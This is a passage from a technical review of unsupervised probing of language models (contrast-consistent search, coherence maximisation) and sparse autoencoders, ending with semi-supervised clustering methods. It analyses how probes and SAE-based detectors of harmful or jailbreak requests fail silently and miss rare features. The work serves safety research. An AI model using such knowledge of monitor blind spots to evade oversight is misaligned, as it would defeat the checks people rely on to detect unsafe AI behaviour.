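To see what the probes learn in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant words to film reviews as a distraction. The task was to tell whether a review was positive or negative, and one text in each contrast pair ended in "positive" and the other in "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both texts in a pair.

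They tested CCS and two simpler methods, PCA and k-means, on the difference between the two activations in each pair. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, all three methods classified the original reviews well. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means had instead sorted the reviews by whether the added word was Banana or Shed. CCS gave mixed results over 50 random starts, but many of its probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

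The activations still contained information about sentiment. A plot of the first three principal components showed a strong division by word and a weaker one by sentiment, and logistic regression trained with labels worked well in all the experiments. Similarly, in the invented photographs, the shape score identified the animals but brightness had the larger variance.

Real datasets are unlikely to contain such odd words, so another test used more natural prompts. Each prompt said that Alice was an expert at classifying reviews and that everyone copied her. It then gave her opinion of the review, randomly set to positive or negative, and asked for the model's answer. All three methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting the review's sentiment.

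Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matches the one at the end of the prompt. This simpler feature explains the results as well as the idea that the probes found Alice's beliefs inside the model. In a subtler test, the prompt did not state her opinion of each text, but explained that she disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means usually still found the correct topic.

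The failures depended on the model and the data. When the task was to choose the topic of an encyclopedia text, PCA and k-means did well on Chinchilla despite the added words, because the correct choice was more prominent in the activations. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training to follow instructions, was less affected by the distractions. The effect was clear in that model only after Farquhar and colleagues had Alice repeat her opinion several times. They suspect that the extra training made the model more robust, although one model is little evidence for this.

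Even ordinary changes in the prompt's wording affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt and better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths. Without labels, a user who tries several prompts has no obvious way to tell which is best for finding what the model knows.

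### How a distraction survives normalisation

CCS can learn the distinction between "Banana" and "Shed" even though it looks for differences within each pair, and both texts in a pair have the same added word. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. A model may represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves, for example whether a text has either "Banana" and "positive" or "Shed" and "negative". That combination differs within a pair because one text has "positive" and the other has "negative".

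Give each feature the value +1 or −1. The ending is +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and the added word is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The combination is their product. Correctness is +1 if the ending matches the review. If half the reviews are positive and the words are independent of sentiment, the differences between the two texts in a pair are:

| Feature in the activations | Before normalising | After ordinary normalisation | After normalising each word's prompts separately |
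|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 2 in every pair | 0 | 0 |
| Added word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word × ending | +2 or −2, depending on the word | +2 or −2 | 0 |
| Correctness | +2 or −2, depending on the review | +2 or −2 | +2 or −2 |

Ordinary normalisation removes the ending because every "positive" text has the same one. The combination averages zero over those texts, so subtracting their average leaves it unchanged, and the probe can use either the combination or correctness. But within the Banana prompts, every "positive" text has the same combination, so subtracting a separate average for those prompts removes it.

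Laurito and colleagues also show why the loss favours the more prominent feature. Let X and Y be the positions of the two normalised activations along some direction. Both average zero, so the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term is positive when the positions tend to have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance in the pair differences therefore tends to meet both of CCS's criteria, and PCA explicitly picks the direction with the highest variance.

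This would explain why the two methods give such similar answers. In *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, Emmons (2023) argued that the contrast pairs produce almost all of the method's success, and that standard unsupervised methods do about as well once they have the pairs. Based on that analysis, Farquhar and colleagues described PCA as 97–98% as effective as CCS. In their own experiments, the two methods agreed on more questions than independent methods with the same accuracies would have. The special structure of truth thus seems to contribute little beyond what the construction of the pairs does.

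Nobody usually knows which distracting features are present, so Laurito and colleagues find them by clustering. Their method, cluster normalisation, averages the two activations in each pair, clusters these averages, and normalises each cluster separately before training the probe. Averaging cancels anything that has opposite values in the two texts, such as correctness, but keeps anything they share, such as the added word. They tested it on Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, with these results:

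| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

The improvements are large in three of the four rows. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than the earlier experiments had suggested. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, although her opinion often distracted the probes on other models. The researchers could not reproduce the result with the anti-capitalist Alice on any of the three models they tried.

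Cluster normalisation assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. The assumption could easily fail, because both texts in a pair contain the same review. If the averages separated positive from negative reviews, each cluster would contain only one sentiment, and normalising it would remove the information about correctness along with the added word. The method also made no difference when the prompt asked for careful, literal answers, because there was no separate distracting feature to remove. It doesn't address the difference between a model's own knowledge and the knowledge of somebody it can simulate.

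### Searching for a coherent set of labels

CCS is now an old method, and a more recent one has produced much better results. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which asks the language model to label a whole set of examples so that the labels fit together. For a labelled set D, the score is

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D),

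where P is the model's probability for label yᵢ on example xᵢ. The sum measures mutual predictability, meaning how well the model can infer each label from the others. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a sum as correct, and α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Suppose the examples are four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests. Labeling all four true would be predictable but contradictory. Labeling only the claims that favor honesty and correct code as true is consistent, and if the model has a concept of harmlessness, each of those two labels makes the other more likely.

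Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step. It typically starts with eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, it picks an example, has the model label it based on the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, though less often as the search goes on. Researchers then fine-tune the model on these labels.

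Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models, using 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the others.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |

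The results are impressive, especially because the comparison favours CCS by using its figures from the best layer of the network and the better of the two directions. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of their own numbers, so they reran the method with the labels removed from the data files, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. They also used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. A production-grade grading model scored it about as highly on average as a version trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code.

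They reply to Farquhar and colleagues that mutual predictability addresses the problem that prominent features other than truth can also satisfy logical consistency. It does rule out some arbitrary labellings, such as those assigned by coin toss, because the model could not infer those labels from one another. But labels based on political leaning or Alice's opinion could also be predictable from one another, so the score alone doesn't guarantee that the method will find the truth.

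To demonstrate this limit, Wen and colleagues imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used ICM to judge which of two poems was better. Its choices matched the user's preference no more often than guessing would, because mentioning the sun had nothing to do with how the model judged poems. The researchers conclude that ICM can only bring out concepts already salient to the model.

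Unlike in CCS and ordinary clustering, the prompt states the target in words, such as whether a claim is true or a reply is helpful. The method may work largely because models have learned from human writing what those words mean. Wen and colleagues still want people to check that a model interprets its instructions as intended.

A theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), reaches a compatible conclusion. It treats ICM and several related methods as searches for behaviour that the original model finds jointly likely, and proves that this works when the model's prior closely approximates the process that generates the data. It classifies the search as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised. The proof helps explain ICM's success, but a user would still need a way to check whether the condition holds for her question.

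ICM's search may not be necessary. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with simpler methods on the same kind of task. One of them, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, puts the model's own labels into the prompt as examples, has it label the data again, and repeats this several times. Its labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less computation to produce.

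### Stress tests with realistic distractions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier evaluations were probably too optimistic. In many of the standard datasets, truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages.

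In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. The researchers added a feature to one of the two solutions at random:

- For sycophancy, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given that solution's answer.
- For punctuation, the solution had extra full stops, question marks and exclamation marks.
- For tense, the solution was in the past or future tense instead of the present.

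They compared each method's accuracy on the modified problems with its accuracy on the unmodified ones. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points under sycophancy. Most stayed within 5 points under punctuation and within 2 points under tense. They explain this by proposing that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is plausible, but they did not measure salience separately, so the ranking comes from the same drops in accuracy that it is meant to explain.

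Another test used political statements with nothing artificial added. Each statement had one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. All the methods predicted political leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, but all except ensembles of PCA probes still did so when it asked whether the statement was factually correct. Results were similar for online comments. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods predicted whether it was toxic at least as well as whether it was explicit.

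The prompts included a plain request for factual correctness, but that was usually not enough. It was as if the biologist in the earlier example had asked for species and still got day and night. This weakens the argument that a prompt can supply the purpose.

Canavan and colleagues also changed the balance of the training data. If every maths solution in the training set is correct, every text that calls a solution true is itself true, and every text that calls one false is itself false. Normalisation should then remove the difference between true and false texts along with the difference between the words "true" and "false", just as batch correction removed the species difference when all the deer pictures were taken during the day. CCS and PCA did get significantly worse in this case. By the same argument, they should also fail when every solution is incorrect, but they did as well as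 with balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising, and it suggests that the simple account of normalisation is incomplete.

Another experiment mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. The researchers measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from within the maths questions. It would be 50% if the scores for the two kinds of question had the same distribution, and close to 100% if nearly all the confidence were about maths. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, even with the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

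They had two ideas for improvement. One was to combine many probes, assuming that at least some would track truth. The other was to add labels from a much easier task, a dataset called larger_than, so that the probe would learn what "true" means on at least one task. They trained a probe on the easy labels and the CCS loss together, and also weighted the probes in an ensemble by how well they did on the easy task. Some of these combinations were more robust to some distractions, but none performed reliably across all the tests. Cluster normalisation brought no appreciable gain when they tried it against sycophancy.

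The study has several limitations. Canavan and colleagues left out some methods, including those that fine-tune the model, so they tested bootstrapped prompting but not the full ICM procedure. They consider some of the datasets unrealistic, particularly the mixture of maths and political opinions. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, and Llama 3.1 is well behind current systems. Truth could be more salient in larger models, and Wen and colleagues found that ICM came closer to training on correct labels with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion. But larger models might also represent other people's opinions more clearly, so the overall effect of scale is hard to predict.

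### Failures that nobody notices

In all these experiments, the researchers had correct labels, which they hid from the methods and used afterwards to find the mistakes. In the situations that motivate the research, there would be no labels to check the answers against. A probe that follows the professor can have a low loss, give confident answers and behave the same way on new questions, so it would pass the usual checks for a real pattern. Canavan and colleagues warn of silent failures in such cases. In their example, a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice might have a flaw that stays hidden until the method fails catastrophically.

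One response, which Burns suggested in 2022, is that a language model may contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. If so, a handful of questions with known answers might be enough, much as three labelled photographs were enough to choose among three ways of splitting the collection. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. They expect more sophisticated consistency tests to face the same problem, but they present this as speculation. Their experiments cover only the methods available at the time.

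Models can outperform people at telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. When Wen and colleagues tested this, people were right about 60% of the time and ICM about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. So ICM must have found something more accurate than the human annotators' judgments. The researchers could confirm this only because the bloggers had stated their gender, and most questions beyond human ability have no such record.

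Testing a method on easy questions does little to show whether it has found the truth or what people believe, because the two are nearly the same on those questions. Suppose people are right about 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and a probe has learned to predict what people believe. On 200 easy questions with known answers, it would make about two mistakes, which an engineer would probably dismiss as noise. On the hard questions, it would be wrong 40% of the time, and people would tend to agree with its mistakes.

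## Sparse autoencoders: whether the features found are the ones needed

Contrast-consistent search looks for one property inside a language model, while researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for thousands at once, hoping that people can then pick out the ones they need. An SAE works on the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are hard to interpret individually because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than there are numbers in its activations by giving each feature its own direction, with only a few features active on any one token.

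An SAE tries to recover those directions. It is an autoencoder whose code z is a list of numbers called latents:

z = f(Ex + b) and x̂ = Dz + c.

Here x stands for the activations, E and D are the encoder's and decoder's weights, b and c are constants, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

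averaged over tokens. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder's code, this one is longer than the input, typically with 16 to 64 times as many latents as there are activation numbers. The second term makes every active latent costly, so most latents are zero on any given token, and λ sets how strong this pressure is. Some versions, called TopK, drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents.

Training does not name the latents. To name one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most and use a language model to describe what they have in common. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave the model up to 15 such texts per latent. They then gave the description to a second copy of the model, which predicted which of 100 other texts activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5.

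*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists some names that this kind of procedure produced for speeches in the US Congress, including "the national debt or debt ceiling" and "a person named Katie or Kathryn". Both are probably real patterns in the speeches, but few political scientists would need the second.

### A feature in one token out of 100,000

Suppose a safety team wants to detect requests for help with poisoning someone. The model has a feature for such requests, which is active on 1 in 100,000 tokens. When active, it adds a vector of length 10 to the activations, at right angles to everything else in them.

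If the SAE has no latent for this feature, it fails to reconstruct the vector, at a cost of 10² = 100. If it has a latent with the right direction and a value of z, the cost is

(10 − z)² + λz.

With λ at 2, the best value of z is 9 and the loss is 1 + 18 = 19, so the latent lowers the loss by 81 each time the feature appears. Averaged over all tokens, that is 0.00081. A feature of the same strength that is active on 1 of every 100 tokens would lower the average loss by 0.81. A feature that common would need a length of only about 1.3 to lower the average loss as much as the poisoning feature does with a length of 10.

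The formula accounts for how often a feature appears and how strong it is, but not for how much it matters to the safety team. If the SAE has too few latents for every feature, it may therefore reach the lowest loss by leaving out the poisoning feature and representing a faint feature of ordinary text instead.

Adding latents makes room for rare features, but an SAE may still learn them slowly. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary gradient training learns a feature's direction more slowly the less often the feature is active. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, in batches of 4,098. The poisoning feature would appear about 5,000 times, in roughly one batch out of 25.

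Korznikov and colleagues tested this bias on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. The rarest features appeared in about 1 sample in 300,000 and the most common in about 1 in 16. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

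Explained variance can be high even when recovery is low because common features account for most of the activity. In this set-up, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. But frequency can't fully explain the gap. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance.

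The sparsity penalty can also split a feature across latents. Suppose the model has one feature for medicines and another for overdoses, and that every mention of an overdose activates both. Each feature adds a vector of length 1, and the two vectors are at right angles. If all latent directions also have length 1, a common choice, then separate latents for the two features add 2λ to the sparsity term when both are active. A single latent that points along the sum of the vectors can reproduce both with a value of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ.

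The loss therefore favours one latent for medicines in ordinary contexts and another for medicines in overdoses. Researchers call this absorption. A pharmacist who monitors the latent named "medicines" would miss the passages about overdoses. The problem would be worse if the two features always appeared together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions, much as the mouse ENCODE data could not separate species from sequencing batch.

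These calculations identify the solutions with the lowest loss, but training may not reach them. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with overlapping features and found that none recovered the full set of true features and none merged them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions typically had a similarity of only 0.5–0.7 to the true ones, and about ten times too many latents were active. Low reconstruction error is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, whether or not training reaches the lowest loss.

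### Features of the text, the model and the task

People who call a latent "meaningful" may have any of three things in mind:

- **The text:** the latent responds to a regularity in what people write.
- **The model:** the language model uses the corresponding feature, so changing it changes the model's output in a predictable way.
- **The task:** the latent helps a user do a particular job better than she could without it.

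A latent can easily meet one of these standards and fail the others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats an SAE's directions as candidate estimates of the model's features, and says that equating the active latents with those features requires further evaluation.

Naming scores mostly measure the first standard, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, had another language model name them, and measured how well each name predicted which tokens activated its latent.

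The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but in the smallest models, random weights produced noticeably lower scores. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. If the input is x = Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying it by a random matrix R gives Rx = (RD)z. The directions change but z does not, so an SAE may still be able to find it. Heap and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but have not shown that it is the cause.

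They also found that latents from random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. For example, one responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still had accurate names. SAEs may therefore find things a model has learned, but the study shows that an average naming score cannot establish that they have.

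### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact (Gemma 2, with about 2 billion parameters) and made parts of the SAE random instead. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values, another fixed the encoder, and a third let the decoder's directions change but kept each at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. They compared these with fully trained SAEs on four tests:

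| Test | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of names | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test replaces some latents for one word with those for another. After a good edit, the model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. This test comes closest to checking whether the model uses a feature.

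The striking results for explained variance and editing depend on the third baseline, which is not very random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length determined by training. When the decoder was completely fixed, editing scores fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with about 0.72–0.74 for the full SAE, and explained variance fell to 0.58. The editing test therefore detects some of what training adds.

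Their concept-detection scores hardly differed. In one setting, the completely fixed decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found the same problem with image models. The score for matching latents to human-labelled concepts rose steadily as an untrained SAE grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, so the paper subtracts the untrained score before comparing designs.

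### Tests on users' tasks

If an SAE separates concepts cleanly, a classifier that uses only a few latents should need less data and be less likely to pick up irrelevant cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the language model's activations.

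Their main comparison imitates an engineer who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance.

SAE probes didn't help on average in harder conditions either. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them with as few as two training examples, with class splits as uneven as 5% to 95%, and with up to half the training labels flipped. On eight tasks where the test data differed systematically from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

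One of these failures shows how a latent can be narrower than its name suggests. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase. The user might have wanted a latent that detects the concept in any language.

The choice of baseline also affected the results. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. SAE probes that used the whole text beat them on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks, but this comparison was unfair because the standard methods still used only the last token. When the researchers gave the standard methods a good way to use the whole text, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

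Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 on a task closer to the safety team's. They wanted to detect harmful intent in chatbot requests, even when the user disguised it with a jailbreak, text designed to get round the model's safeguards. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks not seen in training. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous prompt in capital letters.

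An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A single latent could not fit the training data well. About 20 latents together fit it well, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations x̂ instead of the originals. With their standard SAEs, this lowered AUROC by only 0.0018 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar examples, about 27 times as much. A routine check on familiar held-out data would have suggested that the SAE kept nearly everything the probe needed.

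Smith and colleagues also suggest two other possible causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Or the SAE may represent irrelevant cues just as well as relevant ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents does not favour the right ones. They could not tell which explanation was correct, but this and related work led them to give research on improving SAEs a lower priority.

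The evidence against SAEs as detectors is fairly strong, since both teams used good baselines and one covered many tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the model's own features because, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even the true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept these negative results but argue that they come from tasks poorly suited to SAEs. In probing, the user already knows the concept and can train a classifier for it directly. They argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

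In one of their main examples, Movva and colleagues studied what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. Each name became a hypothesis about what attracts readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

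Peng and colleagues argue that an imperfect latent does less harm here than in a detector, which seems right. If a latent leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label headlines for protests and check whether those headlines do attract readers, without using the latent again.

The example also relies on engagement figures as labels to select the relevant latents from those the SAE found without labels, much as the biologist could use a few labels to choose among several ways of grouping her photographs. This works only if the SAE has a latent for the concept. If it has none for poisoning requests, the safety team will not discover those requests by reading through the latents, and may not realise that anything is missing.

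Both probing studies found SAEs useful for discovering faults in data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless requests from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other differences before comparing the probes, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded mainly to punctuation but could tell ChatGPT's writing from people's in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and people's in a space.

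Kantamneni and colleagues found the same fault without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most. An SAE can still separate cues that one probe would combine, and published SAEs often come with named features. An SAE may therefore be worth using to inspect data even if a team deploys a linear probe.

### Better training for rare features

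Newer designs may fix some of these problems. BeFOND, a method from Vafaii and colleagues, replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation for each input, in which overlapping features compete to explain the activations. It also rescales the training updates so that, in theory, rare and common features are learned at the same local rate. On artificial data with known features, it learned more accurate directions than standard SAEs and detected rare features with few misses or false alarms.

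On activations from Gemma 2, BeFOND detected concepts and edited facts better than the other SAEs tested, and it kept improving as the number of latents grew from about 16,000 to 524,000. At the largest size, after about 6 million training tokens, it matched published SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens at concept detection.

The results on artificial data are more convincing evidence that BeFOND recovers rare features than the concept detection results, because fixed random directions also did well at concept detection. Rescaling the updates changes how quickly the SAE learns the poisoning feature, but the feature still contributes little to the average loss. An SAE with too few latents could therefore still achieve the lowest average loss by leaving the feature out, so the ability to make good use of more latents is probably just as important as rescaling.

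*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the benefit of additional training data shrinks, and that SAEs which behave similarly overall do not necessarily contain the same features. A safety team that found a latent for poisoning requests in one SAE might therefore not find it again after retraining, even if the new SAE scored just as well.

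## Ways of telling a method what the data are for

A safety team cannot make a standard sparse autoencoder prioritize poisoning requests over punctuation, because the training objective doesn't depend on what the team needs. Other methods accept information about the user's needs. Users can supply some of it indirectly by choosing augmentations or curating the data. They can also supply it directly, as pairs of examples that belong together, a second dataset for comparison, a sentence stating the purpose, a few labels, or a record of what to ignore.

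### Pairs that belong together

*Constrained K-means Clustering with Background Knowledge* (Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues, 2001) adapts k-means to use two kinds of constraints on pairs of examples. A must-link constraint requires two examples to share a cluster, and a cannot-link constraint forbids it. The algorithm first works out what the constraints imply. For example, if A must link to B and B cannot link to C, then A cannot link to C. It then runs k-means as usual, except that it assigns each example to the nearest cluster that the example can join without breaking a constraint.

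They tested this on finding the lanes of a road from the recorded positions of cars. Positions from a car that does not change lanes must be grouped together, and two positions at least four metres apart across the road cannot be in the same lane. On 20 stretches of road, adding these two rules to the clustering raised average accuracy from 58.0% to 98.6%. Accuracy here is the share of all pairs of positions that are correctly put together or kept apart. The rules without any clustering scored 50.4%.

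The rules worked so well partly because they covered much of the data. In other experiments, Wagstaff and colleagues drew random constraints from labelled datasets and measured accuracy on examples that no constraint affected. With 100 constraints, this accuracy rose from 87% to 98% on a soybean dataset and from 69% to 82% on a mushroom dataset. On tic-tac-toe positions, even 500 constraints raised it only from 51% to 56%. Accuracy on the whole tic-tac-toe dataset reached 92%, but mostly because the constraints corrected the examples they applied to.

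The same would happen with the camera-trap photographs. Suppose the biologist has 10,000 of them, described by brightness and shape as before, and links ten pairs, each with a day picture and a night picture of the same species. Splitting the collection by light instead of species lowers the k-means objective by about 80,000. Moving one night picture into the day cluster raises it by about 36. The program can therefore satisfy all ten constraints by moving ten night pictures, which raises the objective by about 360, and still sort nearly everything else by light.

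The program can also return no clusters, because it stops when it reaches an example that has no permitted cluster. For example, if no two of three photographs may share a cluster, the program cannot sort them into two clusters. Davidson and Ravi show in *Clustering With Constraints* that deciding whether any clustering satisfies all the constraints is in general NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

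### Learning a distance from the pairs

Pairs are more useful if they change how the method measures distance, because that affects every photograph. Xing, Jordan and colleagues (2002), in *Distance Metric Learning with Application to Clustering with Side-Information*, proposed this because data often have many plausible clusterings, and a user who disliked the one from k-means could only adjust the distance by hand. Their method learns a table of weights B for the squared distance

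d²(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ B (x − x′).

The method minimizes the total squared distance between similar pairs, while requiring the distances between dissimilar pairs to add up to at least 1. Without that requirement, setting all the weights to zero would be the best solution.

Bar-Hillel, Hertz and colleagues (2005), in *Learning a Mahalanobis Metric from Equivalence Constraints*, developed a simpler method that needs only similar examples. It is called relevant component analysis (RCA) and has three main steps:

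1. Take small groups of examples known to belong together, and subtract each group's average from its members.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix Ĉ of what remains. This is the variation that the user has implicitly declared irrelevant.
3. Use the inverse of Ĉ as B. Directions in which group members differ then count for less, and directions in which they agree count for more.

The two photographs in each of the biologist's ten pairs differ in brightness by about 6, so each lies about 3 from the pair's average, and the variance of brightness in Ĉ is about 9.1. Shape differs only by random scatter, so its variance is about 0.125. RCA divides each feature by the square root of its variance, which shrinks brightness by a factor of about 8.5 relative to shape. As calculated earlier, PCA finds the species once brightness is shrunk by a factor of about 2.7, and two-means does so at about 3, so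 both would now find the species. Even five pairs would nearly always be enough.

The two photographs in each pair must differ in the nuisance feature, however. If the biologist takes both from the same burst, the pairs are correct but give no evidence that light is irrelevant. Brightness and shape then vary within pairs only by scatter, so RCA rescales them equally and day/night stays the stronger pattern.

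Bar-Hillel and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. They first tested RCA on 1,920 photographs of 30 faces, where changes in lighting made pictures of one person differ more than pictures of different people. With information about which faces matched for 10% of the images, RCA performed much closer to a method that used every label than to PCA. They then grouped frames from a surveillance camera by video clip, which took no human effort because each clip showed one person. RCA still helped, but less. They suggest that neighbouring frames were too alike to show how much a person's appearance can vary.

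On six standard datasets, using pairs to learn a distance improved k-means much more than using them only as constraints, as expected from the calculation for the photographs. RCA did about as well as Xing and colleagues' method on those datasets and better on the faces, although the face comparison comes from RCA's own developers. When there are many features, RCA can magnify faint noise, so an analyst usually has to discard some dimensions first.

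Ignoring dissimilar pairs loses little information when there are many classes. With 60 species, two photographs have 3,600 possible combinations of labels. Knowing that the species match leaves 60 combinations, while knowing that they differ leaves 3,540. With only deer and foxes, either fact leaves two of the four combinations, so the biologist would have more reason to use both kinds of pair.

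### A comparison set

It may be easier to collect data that lack the pattern of interest than to find pairs that share it. Camera traps, for example, produce many empty frames, which show how the light varies without any animals. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, use such a background set to change what PCA looks for. Their method picks the direction v, of length 1, that maximises

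vᵀ(C_X − αC_Y)v,

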